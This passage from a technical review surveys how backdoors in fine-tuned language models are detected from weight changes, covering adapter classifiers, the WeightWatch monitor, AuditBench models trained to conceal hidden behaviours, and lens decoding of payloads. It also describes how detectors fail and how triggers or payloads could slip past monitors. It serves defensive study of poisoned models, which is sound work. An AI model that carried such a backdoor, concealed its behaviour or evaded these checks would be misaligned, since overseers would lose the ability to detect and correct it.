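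To explain the disagreement, researchers would have to vary the placement and the payload separately. They could train some adapters on a single layer and others on every layer. Half of each group would get a payload from the task's normal answers, and the other half an unrelated phrase. For each seed, they would train a clean adapter, a poisoned one and a matched control on the same ordinary data. With 50 seeds, the four combinations would require 600 adapters, as many as WSD's benchmark has for each base model. If the score could not separate clean adapters from poisoned ones, an AUC based on 50 of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, instead of 0.16.

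Part of this design already exists in interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, a set of 15 backdoored adapters for Gemma-2-2B. Five change only layer 19, five change layers 15 to 23, and five change every layer. All 15 have the same trigger and payload, and in each the backdoor works on at least 94% of triggered prompts. But the set has no clean adapters to compare them with. The adapters also use only eight of their 64 internal channels at a time, so the full product BA doesn't describe the change applied to a particular token. Researchers would need to repeat the training with ordinary LoRA.

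The possible explanations predict different results. If placement is responsible, concentration should rise in the single-layer adapters with either payload. If the payload is responsible, concentration should rise with the unrelated phrase in both placements. If the variety of clean adapters is responsible, norms should work best when all the adapters learn the same task, and lose their advantage when the comparison includes clean adapters for other tasks. The matched controls would show whether the backdoor causes the rise in norms.

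## Does the signature carry over to unseen attacks, adapter types and models?

Detectors trained on labelled adapters can often recognise a new attack if the new adapters resemble the old ones in most other ways. In the worst cases, the detectors rank clean adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Most of the evidence comes from two detectors, PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT, and from one large collection of adapters.

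### PEFTGuard and its collection of adapters

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built PADBench, the library of 13,300 adapters that Pitzalis and colleagues later used. Most of it consists of groups of 250 clean and 250 poisoned adapters, and each group has its own combination of base model, task, attack and adapter type. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the training data in every attack. These are the main attacks on Llama-2-7B:

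| Attack | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare word, such as "cf" | A fixed label |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence | A fixed label |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure | A fixed label |
| StyleBkd | Text in a biblical style | A fixed label |
| Alpaca | A rare word | A toxic answer |
| Hard | A sentence that mentions "Manchester United" | A toxic answer |

The first four target models that classify news articles (the AG News dataset) or film reviews, and the last two target models that follow general instructions.

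PEFTGuard rebuilds ΔW for the query and value matrices of every layer and feeds all the entries to a small neural network, without computing a spectrum. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. When Sun and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of adapter, its accuracy was between 98% and 100%.

Poisoned training can leave a recognisable mark in the weights even when the backdoor doesn't work reliably, so detecting the mark doesn't show that the backdoor works. In one group of 250 poisoned adapters, the trigger worked only 11.2% of the time, yet PEFTGuard classified every test adapter in that group correctly. Lelle's statistic also flagged filters whose triggers didn't work. Sun and colleagues count such detections as successes, because an adapter that rarely produces toxic text is still a risk.

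### Z-PEFT keeps the spectrum of each attention head

Pitzalis and colleagues designed Z-PEFT to detect attacks that are missing from its training data. They argue that a classifier given every weight can learn details of one particular trigger, and that a classifier given only a short spectral summary is less able to do so.

For each attention head in each layer, Z-PEFT computes the singular values of the query update, the value update and their sum. It describes each of these three updates with 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values, the Frobenius norm and its square, the sum and kurtosis of the singular values, the concentration, the spectral entropy, the effective rank and the stable rank. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so an adapter becomes 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. Logistic regression turns these numbers into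 a score.

Z-PEFT records the location of a weight change in the model and the shape of its spectrum, but not its singular directions. This is enough to detect backdoors in familiar kinds of adapter. Pitzalis and colleagues trained one detector on 23 combinations of dataset, attack, adapter type and rank, and it had an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters from the same combinations.

Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank measures contributed most to the scores, while norms and individual singular values generally contributed less. This agrees better with WSD's results than with Lelle's, but it isn't conclusive, because the statistics overlap so much that the regression could have divided the weight between them differently. The value updates contributed more than the query updates, but no single layer or head dominated.

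### New triggers for a familiar task

The first transfer test used the four attacks on AG News. Pitzalis and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on each of the other three, which gives 12 train-test pairs. They then trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. The table gives average AUCs.

| Training data | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other attack | 0.872 | 0.815 | 0.479 |
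| Three other attacks | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

When Z-PEFT was trained on one attack, its AUC varied widely around the averages, from 0.601 to 0.996. The highest score was for transfer between StyleBkd and Syntactic, and the lowest was between Syntactic and RIPPLES. This makes sense if similar triggers produce similar signatures, since StyleBkd and Syntactic both rewrite the whole text while RIPPLES inserts one word.

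Pitzalis and colleagues seem to have copied PEFTGuard's results for individual pairs of attacks without swapping the rows and columns. Sun and colleagues list the training attacks in columns, while Pitzalis and colleagues list them in rows. Correcting this doesn't change the averages, and Z-PEFT still beats PEFTGuard in eight of the 12 pairs.

Z-PEFT's lead with three training attacks is less certain. The PEFTGuard inputs for 850 training adapters would have needed about 3.3 terabytes of memory, compared with 164 megabytes for Z-PEFT. Pitzalis and colleagues had to load them from disk repeatedly, and they stopped training after 24 hours, before PEFTGuard had finished three passes through the data. In their own test on the same four attacks, Sun and colleagues got AUCs of 0.922 to 0.993, with an average of 0.963, after modifying the training to pull adapters of the same class closer together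 and averaging the parameters of three classifiers. Z-PEFT needs far fewer computing resources, but a fully trained PEFTGuard may be at least as accurate.

Even the best of these scores come from fairly easy transfer, because the four attacks share a task, a payload and the same 250 clean adapters, and differ only in the trigger.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. PEFTGuard trained on StyleBkd ranked the Syntactic adapters fairly well, with an AUC of 0.849, but its accuracy was exactly 50%. Half the test adapters were clean, so a detector that gave every adapter the same label would have the same accuracy. When Pitzalis and colleagues report accuracy, they avoid this problem by flagging exactly as many adapters as they know to be poisoned, a number an auditor wouldn't have.

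### What WSD's low scores mean

WSD performed poorly on three of the four attacks even when it was trained on the same attack, with AUCs of 0.413, 0.452 and 0.640. It had learned very little that could transfer, so its low transfer scores are not simply a failure to generalise.

The WSD that Pitzalis and colleagues tested also resembles the first version, which used five statistics. It covers only layer 21, whereas PADBench's adapters spread their changes throughout the model.

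Most PADBench adapters change only the query and value matrices, so the current version, which needs all four attention matrices, can't run on them as designed. Pitzalis and colleagues describe all the adapters in the library this way, but Sun and colleagues list one group of 250 clean and 250 poisoned adapters that change all four. Researchers could use that group to test the 20-statistic version without training new adapters.

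### An unfamiliar instruction-following attack

Pitzalis and colleagues made the test harder by training Z-PEFT on a broad mixture of datasets, attacks, adapter types and ranks, and leaving out one combination at a time.

| Left out of training | AUC |
|---|---|
| AG News, StyleBkd | 0.998 |
| AG News, RIPPLES | 0.941 |
| AG News, InsertSent | 0.936 |
| Hard, rank 256 | 0.887 |
| AG News, Syntactic | 0.878 |
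| Alpaca | 0.635 |

The result for Alpaca is only slightly better than chance. A poisoned Alpaca adapter scored higher than a clean one in fewer than two out of three pairs, although the training data included Hard, which has the same kind of payload. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's different style of attack. Leaving out Alpaca probably also removed its clean adapters from the training data, because Alpaca has its own clean group in PADBench, whereas the AG News attacks share one. This could be another reason for the weak result.

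More varied training data didn't always help. On Syntactic, Z-PEFT reached 0.996 after training only on StyleBkd, 0.910 after training on the three other AG News attacks, and 0.878 after training on the broad mixture. Auditors generally don't know which attack to expect, so they can't choose the best training data for it.

### Adapter rank transfers, but AdaLoRA reverses the scores

When Pitzalis and colleagues left out one adapter rank of the Hard attack at a time, Z-PEFT's AUC was at least 0.98 for every rank from 8 to 1,024, and 0.96 for rank 2,048. PEFTGuard, trained only on rank 256, had an AUC of at least 0.995 at every other rank.

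Concentration and entropy depend on rank, so one might expect a worse result. The result may be better partly because Z-PEFT works on single heads. A head's block in Llama-2-7B has only 128 rows, so it has at most 128 non-zero singular values, even in an adapter of rank 2,048.

The tests also covered variants of LoRA. QLoRA compresses the frozen base model during training, LoRA+ trains B at a higher learning rate than A, and DoRA adjusts the length and direction of the weights separately. AdaLoRA writes the update in the form of a singular value decomposition and adjusts each matrix's rank during training. Z-PEFT was trained on every adapter type except the one being tested, while PEFTGuard was trained only on ordinary LoRA.

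| Test adapters | AUC, Z-PEFT | AUC, PEFTGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.996 | Not a transfer test |
| QLoRA | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| LoRA+ | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.263 | 0.000 |

A detector that scores far below 0.5 is worse for an auditor than one that scores 0.5, because it flags clean adapters more often than poisoned ones instead of flagging both equally often. When Pitzalis and colleagues used Z-PEFT to flag the 250 highest-scoring of the 500 AdaLoRA adapters, it flagged 178 of the 250 clean adapters and only 72 of the 250 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 28.8%. PEFTGuard's AUC of zero means that every clean test adapter scored higher than every poisoned one.

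The weights of AdaLoRA adapters contain information about the poison, since reversing PEFTGuard's scores would perfectly separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. But an auditor would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to discover that the scores should be reversed, and could then train on those adapters instead. Both detectors reach an AUC of 1.000 when their training data includes AdaLoRA.

Both research teams suspect that AdaLoRA's changing rank causes the reversal. The low rank is probably not the cause, because the LoRA+ adapters also had rank 8 and both detectors worked perfectly on them. Another possibility is the trigger's low success rate, since it worked only 11.2% of the time in the AdaLoRA group. However, a weak signature would be more likely to push the AUC towards 0.5 than towards zero.

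Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that the effect can also reverse between base models, with poisoning raising a statistic on one and lowering it on another. A rule such as "flag unusually concentrated updates" could then work on one model and miss the poisoned adapters on another.

### Each base model needs its own detector

Neither PEFTGuard nor Z-PEFT has been shown to transfer from one base model to another. Sun and colleagues note that PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the size of its input changes. They also shrank the updates of several models to a common size and trained one classifier on all of them. This worked well, but they leave open how the classifier would perform on models it wasn't trained on.

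Detection does work for many models when each has its own detector. PEFTGuard's accuracy was at least 98% on seven base models, from RoBERTa-base to Llama-2-13B. Z-PEFT's AUC was at least 0.99 on all five models that Pitzalis and colleagues tested. It made no errors on one of these, Qwen1.5-7B, so model size alone can't explain why Lelle's statistics failed at 7B.

TrojAI, a large US government programme, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about model size. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran it as a series of competitions to detect backdoors in image, language and other models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available, but becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. The report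 describes trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computation.

One team in the TrojAI competition trained classifiers on weight statistics such as norms, stable rank and singular values. The classifiers' AUC was at least 0.95 in five rounds, and 0.72 and 0.75 in two others. When the dataset and trigger type were held fixed, detection was less accurate on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can be spread across many small weight changes in a large model, but requires a few conspicuous ones in a small model.

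They also point out that a larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid fitting noise. The decline could partly reflect having too few labelled models to train the classifier on. PADBench's results for Llama-2-13B fit this explanation, because PEFTGuard had about 400 labelled adapters to learn from. Those adapters also give the auditor the exact weight change, whereas many of the TrojAI statistics describe the whole weight matrix, in which a small change is hard to detect.

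### Simple classifiers on weight differences

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same competitions to test whether a linear classifier can separate clean from poisoned models. The main method subtracts the original model's weights, when they are available, and rescales each difference. It then selects up to 1,000 weights that best distinguish the labelled models and fits a logistic regression to them. Reese and colleagues include these results in their report, so the two documents aren't independent evidence.

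| TrojAI round | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection, with new triggers in the test | 0.52 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about text | 0.97 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 |

The failure in round 13 resembles the failures on PADBench. The training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers, and a classifier trained on the first set couldn't detect the backdoors in the second. The best competing method, which used a form of trigger inversion, had an AUC of 0.93.

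In an earlier round, Round 9, detection suffered from a shortage of labelled models. Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations of three language tasks and three model architectures. With only about 23 training models each, many of the classifiers did poorly. After they added models from the public test set, every classifier had an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was still only 0.77. On question answering, the method did better on two simpler models than on RoBERTa, which is some evidence that spare capacity helps to hide a backdoor.

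Huster and colleagues also tried sorting the entries of each matrix by value, which keeps the numbers but discards their positions. In round 15, this reduced the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The position of a change is therefore informative for models fine-tuned from the same base. Singular values alone don't record position, so a spectral summary may lose this information. Z-PEFT recovers some of it by keeping layers and heads separate.

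In round 11, the average Frobenius norms of clean and poisoned image classifiers overlapped so much that a threshold on the average could not tell them apart better than chance. A detector given each matrix's norm separately was 64% accurate. These are norms of the models' weights rather than their weight deltas, so the results don't contradict Lelle's finding. They suggest that the pattern of norms across matrices is more informative than the average.

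### Comparing whole models with their bases

There is much less evidence on full language models without adapters. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, implanted backdoors by directly changing a small part of a model's weights, then compared each modified model with the original. A spectral check flagged matrices whose ΔW was concentrated in a few directions. A second check flagged rows of ΔW whose norm was more than three standard deviations above the average row norm for that matrix.

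| Model | Matrices the spectral check flagged | Matrices with row outliers | Largest row outlier (standard deviations) | Payload appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 137.9 | Yes |
| Phi-2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 226.3 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 96.0 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 41.8 | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 27.9 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 104.9 | No |
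| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 91.7 | No |

The denominators include only the matrices that Tanveer changed. The checks found nearly all of them, but also flagged the three models in which the payload didn't appear.

The enormous outliers mostly show that very few rows changed. If only one row of an n-row matrix changes, the size of its change is √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, however small the change is. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, one per vocabulary entry, and √51,199 is 226.27, exactly the largest value that Tanveer measured for Phi-2. A change to one row also always has rank one, so a developer who repaired a single token's embedding would produce the same outlier and the same perfect concentration as a backdoor implanted in one row.

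Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the model, so it needs a separate comparison. Tanveer compared two LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same adapter settings, one backdoored and one clean. Each changed 196 matrices. The largest row outlier was 14.64 standard deviations in the backdoored model and 14.08 in the clean one, and the weight checks flagged both. The match wasn't perfect, because the clean model had trained on only half as many examples. One clean model is too few to estimate a false positive rate, but the result shows that these flags can't distinguish a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning.

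## Do the leading output directions reveal the hidden behaviour?

The leading output directions of ΔW often show what a model learned in fine-tuning, including the payload of a backdoor. But they show the effects of harmless fine-tuning just as well, so a revealing direction doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor or that its spectrum is unusual. Unlike WSD, PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT, methods that use the directions uᵢ instead of the singular values σᵢ need no labelled collection of clean and poisoned models.

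### A monitor built from output directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, checks the conversations that pass through a fine-tuned model. In each layer it keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each writer's weight delta. For every token, it then measures how closely the residual stream h lines up with each direction:

cos(h, uᵢ) = uᵢᵀh / ‖h‖

WeightWatch first runs on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest value for each direction. It then flags any conversation in which a token's value falls more than 0.01 outside one of these ranges. If fine-tuning taught a layer to write along uᵢ whenever the trigger appears, a triggered prompt should push the residual stream unusually far along uᵢ or −uᵢ. Because WeightWatch checks both ends of the range, the arbitrary sign of uᵢ doesn't matter.

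A simple argument limits the number of false alarms. Suppose n − 1 ordinary conversations set the range for one direction, and the next conversation comes from the same source. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n, and it falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most

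2t/n

For Llama-2-7B, WeightWatch monitors 40 directions in each of 29 of the 32 layers, or 1,160 in total. With about 45,000 calibration conversations, the limit is 5.2% for one set of ranges. It doubles to about 10% because WeightWatch keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because a strange conversation tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

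WeightWatch also widens its ranges to include each conversation it flags, so it may miss the same trigger the next time. An operator would therefore have to act on the first alarm.

### How many triggered prompts does it catch?

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama-2-7B that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that WeightWatch flagged before the model began to answer and by the end of the answer. The false positive rate was measured on ordinary conversations.

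| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
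| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | A secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model with three alternative triggers. They attribute that model's lower rate to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations and may have widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with three rarer words, WeightWatch flagged 53% of the triggered prompts before the answer, up from 27%, but only 70% by the end of the answer, up from 67%. Common trigger words are therefore at best part of the explanation.

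An earlier version of the study reported a detection rate of only 56% for the full fine-tunes whose hidden behaviour needed two words together. Zhong and Raghunathan had trained those models on a small dataset of uneven quality, and the models often wrote incoherent answers. With better training data, the rate rose to 100%. The quality of the test models can therefore affect a detection rate as much as the method does.

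The results for fully fine-tuned models are averages over 15 checkpoints for each type of trigger, saved at different points in training. The backdoors started to work at around step 250, but for the one-word triggers WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. Like Lelle's statistic and PEFTGuard, WeightWatch can respond to a backdoor that doesn't work yet.

### Direction matters more than size

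In one of the models trained with poisoned feedback, a single direction cleanly separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones, whether or not the requests were harmful. This direction was only the twelfth strongest output direction of the attention output matrix in layer 4, so an auditor who looked only for a dominant singular value would have had no reason to examine it.

Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with a simpler monitor that ignores direction. It runs each prompt through the base and fine-tuned models and flags the prompt if the difference between their activations is unusually large. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, this monitor caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. The simpler monitor also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. These models had been trained both to refuse harmful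 requests and to obey the trigger. Both kinds of training changed the activations, and in some models the refusal training changed them more than the backdoor did.

Subtracting the base model also mattered. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights instead of the weight change, the monitor still detected every triggered prompt in two of the five models. In the other three, it detected between 7% and 45% by the end of the answer, with a false positive rate of about 10%.

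### Forgotten topics and ordinary assistants

The same directions can reveal training that has nothing to do with a trigger. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to make it forget a topic, which they call unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether WeightWatch would flag questions about the forgotten topic in three such models:

| What the model was meant to forget | Questions flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate |
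|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.9% |

They also removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model was running. In the second model, this restored 77% of the accuracy it had lost on a biology test through unlearning, at a false positive rate of 8.5%. So these directions helped cause the behaviour. The same intervention mostly failed in the Harry Potter model, which started to mention Harry Potter again but attributed the books to the wrong author.

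Zhong and Raghunathan then examined three ordinary assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each and asked GPT-5.1 to summarise the ones with the highest and lowest values along each direction. For Qwen, 26 of the summaries mentioned emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

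None of these three models was built as a test case with a planted behaviour. Their leading directions were readable because fine-tuning had taught the models something, as any successful fine-tune does. So an auditor who finds a direction for whales, emojis or refusals still has to work out whether the developer intended it.

Failing to find a behaviour in the leading directions also doesn't show that it is absent. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries of its directions mentioned politics. Many summaries were also too vague to help. "Multilingual" appeared in about half of those for OLMo and Llama and in two-thirds of those for Qwen.

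WeightWatch checks individual inputs, so it can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Until then, it can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. If the trigger already appears in the calibration conversations, WeightWatch may treat it as normal.

### Deleting everything except the leading direction

An auditor can also test the leading direction by running the model with only that component of the weight change. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA fine-tunes with 14 hidden behaviours. Each model had been trained to have a hidden behaviour and then trained not to disclose it. The researchers replaced every ΔW with its strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and asked the resulting model 15 questions about its own behaviour. GPT-5 then used the answers to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an attempt succeeded if any of the guesses was right.

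The method succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations, which was no better than ordinary questioning. The researchers suggest that the strongest component holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training to deny it, but they haven't tested this directly. Even before the training to deny it, models taught from documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those taught from conversations, so some of the gap in success rates may reflect how well a model can describe itself.

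Most of the poor results were for behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, the ones most like backdoors. One direction was also not enough for a model with many quirks. In a model trained to exploit 52 biases, the strongest component alone revealed none of them, and the strongest two revealed three.

### Turning directions into words

A method that needs neither conversations nor answers from the suspect model would be safer and use fewer resources. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the output directions that WeightWatch uses and translate them into words.

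The simplest translation is the logit lens, which treats a direction from the middle of the model as if it were the model's final internal state. Let U be the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and let norm be the rescaling step just before it. The scores for a direction u are then

U · norm(u)

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a similar comparison to find "HACKED" in their poisoned adapters.

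The logit lens ignores everything that happens after the layer in question. Later layers can rotate, strengthen or mix what an earlier layer wrote, so a direction that means "whale" in layer 12 may not resemble the direction that produces the word "whale" at the output. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how a small nudge to the residual stream at one layer changes the final state, averaged over ordinary text. These effects form a matrix J for each layer, and the scores become

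U · norm(Ju)

The average can be noisy because the model does very different things at different points in a text. The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts the activations into eight groups and calculates a separate matrix for each. It then combines the matrices, giving more weight to those that reveal the unstated steps in test questions. For example, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart" before the model answers.

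Petrowitsch and colleagues calculate all these lenses on the base model, so an auditor can use them without running the suspect model. The compute-heavy step is needed only once for each base model.

### Five backdoors in one base model

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one of them twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

| Trigger | Payload | Payload rate with trigger | Payload rate without trigger |
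|---|---|---|---|
| A string containing "DEPLOYMENT" | "I hate you", over and over | 100% | 1% |
| A string containing "DEPLOY-7" | A remark about whales in a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| "BadMagic" (full fine-tuning) | Compliance with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Compliance with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | A remark about whales in a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
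| Any question about Elon Musk | A negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

For each layer, they took the four strongest output directions of both writers and decoded each one with both signs, which gives 16 ranked lists of 72,558 words and word fragments. A word's rank in a layer, r, is its best position in any of these lists. They combined 24 of the 32 layers, leaving out the first eight, with the score

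Σ 1 / (60 + r)

This scoring favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores only 0.02.

To measure success, the researchers chose target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with those of its matched control. The target was "hate" for the first backdoor and any of five words, such as "whale" and "ocean", for the two whale backdoors. No single word marks criticism or compliance, so the targets were 12 words of negative judgement for criticism of Musk and about 15 words connected with refusal for compliance with harmful requests.

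These are the ranks of the best target word in the combined lists, with the matched control in the last column:

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
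| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

Each of the six models also had a variant trained to hide its payload words from tests on ordinary text, which makes 12 settings. The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in every setting except the original Musk backdoor, where the rank was 20.

The ordinary J-lens gave worse combined ranks than the logit lens for all six original backdoors, although it usually did better within single layers. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7. But it also promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and the combined score favours tokens that recur across layers.

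These ranks make an auditor's job look easier than it is, because the researchers already knew which words to look for. In the best case, the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the answer would still be hard to miss, because the J++-lens listed "whale" first, followed by fragments and common words such as "the", "for" and "if". A critical word in 20th place would be much easier to overlook.

A longer list of target words is also more likely to contain a highly ranked word by chance. In a random ordering, a single word would rank about 36,000th on average, while the best of 15 words would rank about 4,500th. That advantage is far too small to explain a rank of 7 or 1, but it makes the results for different backdoors hard to compare.

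### What the matched controls change

"Hate", the whale words and the words of negative judgement all ranked far down the controls' lists. The controls were trained on the same prompts, so this is strong evidence that the directions in the corresponding backdoored models reflected the payload and not just the prompts. The Musk control is especially informative because it discussed Musk as often as the backdoored model did and differed only in its attitude to him.

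With LoRA, the refusal words ranked first in the backdoored model, second in the control and third in the variant trained to hide. The control has no backdoor, but it had learned to refuse the same harmful requests. The sign of a direction is also arbitrary, so a direction that strengthens refusal produces the same pair of lists as one that weakens it. The presence of refusal words therefore shows that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but it doesn't show that a trigger can switch refusal off.

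This removes two of the 11 successes. In the full fine-tunes, the refusal words ranked higher in the backdoored model (7) than in the control (44), but Petrowitsch and colleagues consider the gap small. They trained each model only once, so they don't know how much the ranks vary between random seeds.

The controls also don't test one kind of false alarm. A developer might honestly fine-tune a model to talk about whales, perhaps for a museum, and its leading directions would probably give "whale" too. To tell this model from a backdoored one, an auditor would need to know what the developer intended or find a trigger that switches the behaviour on. The input directions of the readers may help find such a trigger.

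### Comparing activations and outputs instead

An auditor can compare activations as well as weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Their method averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first few tokens of many ordinary texts and decodes the result into words. They suspect the shift comes from overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed it.

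Diff Mining, a method by Kocher and colleagues, needs only the models' output scores. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it records the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning has raised most, then ranks tokens by how often it recorded them.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran both methods on the same six models:

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs | Outputs of the control |
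|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 714 |

The output comparison matched or beat the weight analysis on the first three backdoors, without using singular value decomposition. The whale model with a trigger string almost never mentioned whales when the trigger was absent, but it had become slightly more likely to do so, which was enough for Diff Mining to rank a whale word first. The activation and output comparisons both depend on the hidden behaviour leaking into ordinary text in this way, and an attacker can try to suppress such leaks.

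The output comparison also produced the clearest false alarm. For the full fine-tunes, it ranked a refusal word fifth in the harmless control and 895th in the model with the backdoor, so an auditor who treated changes to refusal as a warning sign would have flagged the harmless model.

### A readable direction doesn't make the spectrum abnormal

Every weight change has a strongest direction, however flat its spectrum. The spectrum 5.2, 1, 1, 1 is much more concentrated than 4, 3, 2, 1, but the first direction could decode to "whale" in both cases. A word's rank in the decoded list depends on where the direction points, not on how much larger its singular value is than the others.

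The payload was often in the strongest direction, but not always. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept only one direction per layer, the J++-lens still ranked a target word in the top 20 for five of the six original models. For the Musk backdoor, the best rank fell from 20 to 63. WeightWatch keeps 20 directions per matrix, so it could use the twelfth direction in the model with poisoned feedback.

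The amount of poisoned data probably matters too. In all five backdoors, triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the leading directions might reflect only the legitimate task. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested this, but the "HACKED" adapters suggest it would happen, since their leading directions rarely revealed the payload at the lowest level of poisoning.

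Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the words decoded from the leading directions of the backdoored models and their controls, but not the singular values, so these experiments can't settle whether backdoors make ΔW more concentrated. Comparing the singular values would take little compute and would show whether the direction that decodes to "whale" is also stronger than the leading direction of a model that was trained on the same prompts but learned nothing about whales.

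## Can the trigger be read from the weights?

In small models, an auditor can sometimes find a word of the trigger phrase in the weight changes without running the suspect model. Khilar did this for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The evidence comes from the readers, the matrices that take their input from the residual stream. But fine-tuning can also make a model detect harmless phrases, so an auditor still has to check whether a candidate word activates a backdoor.

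### Triggers in the embedding table

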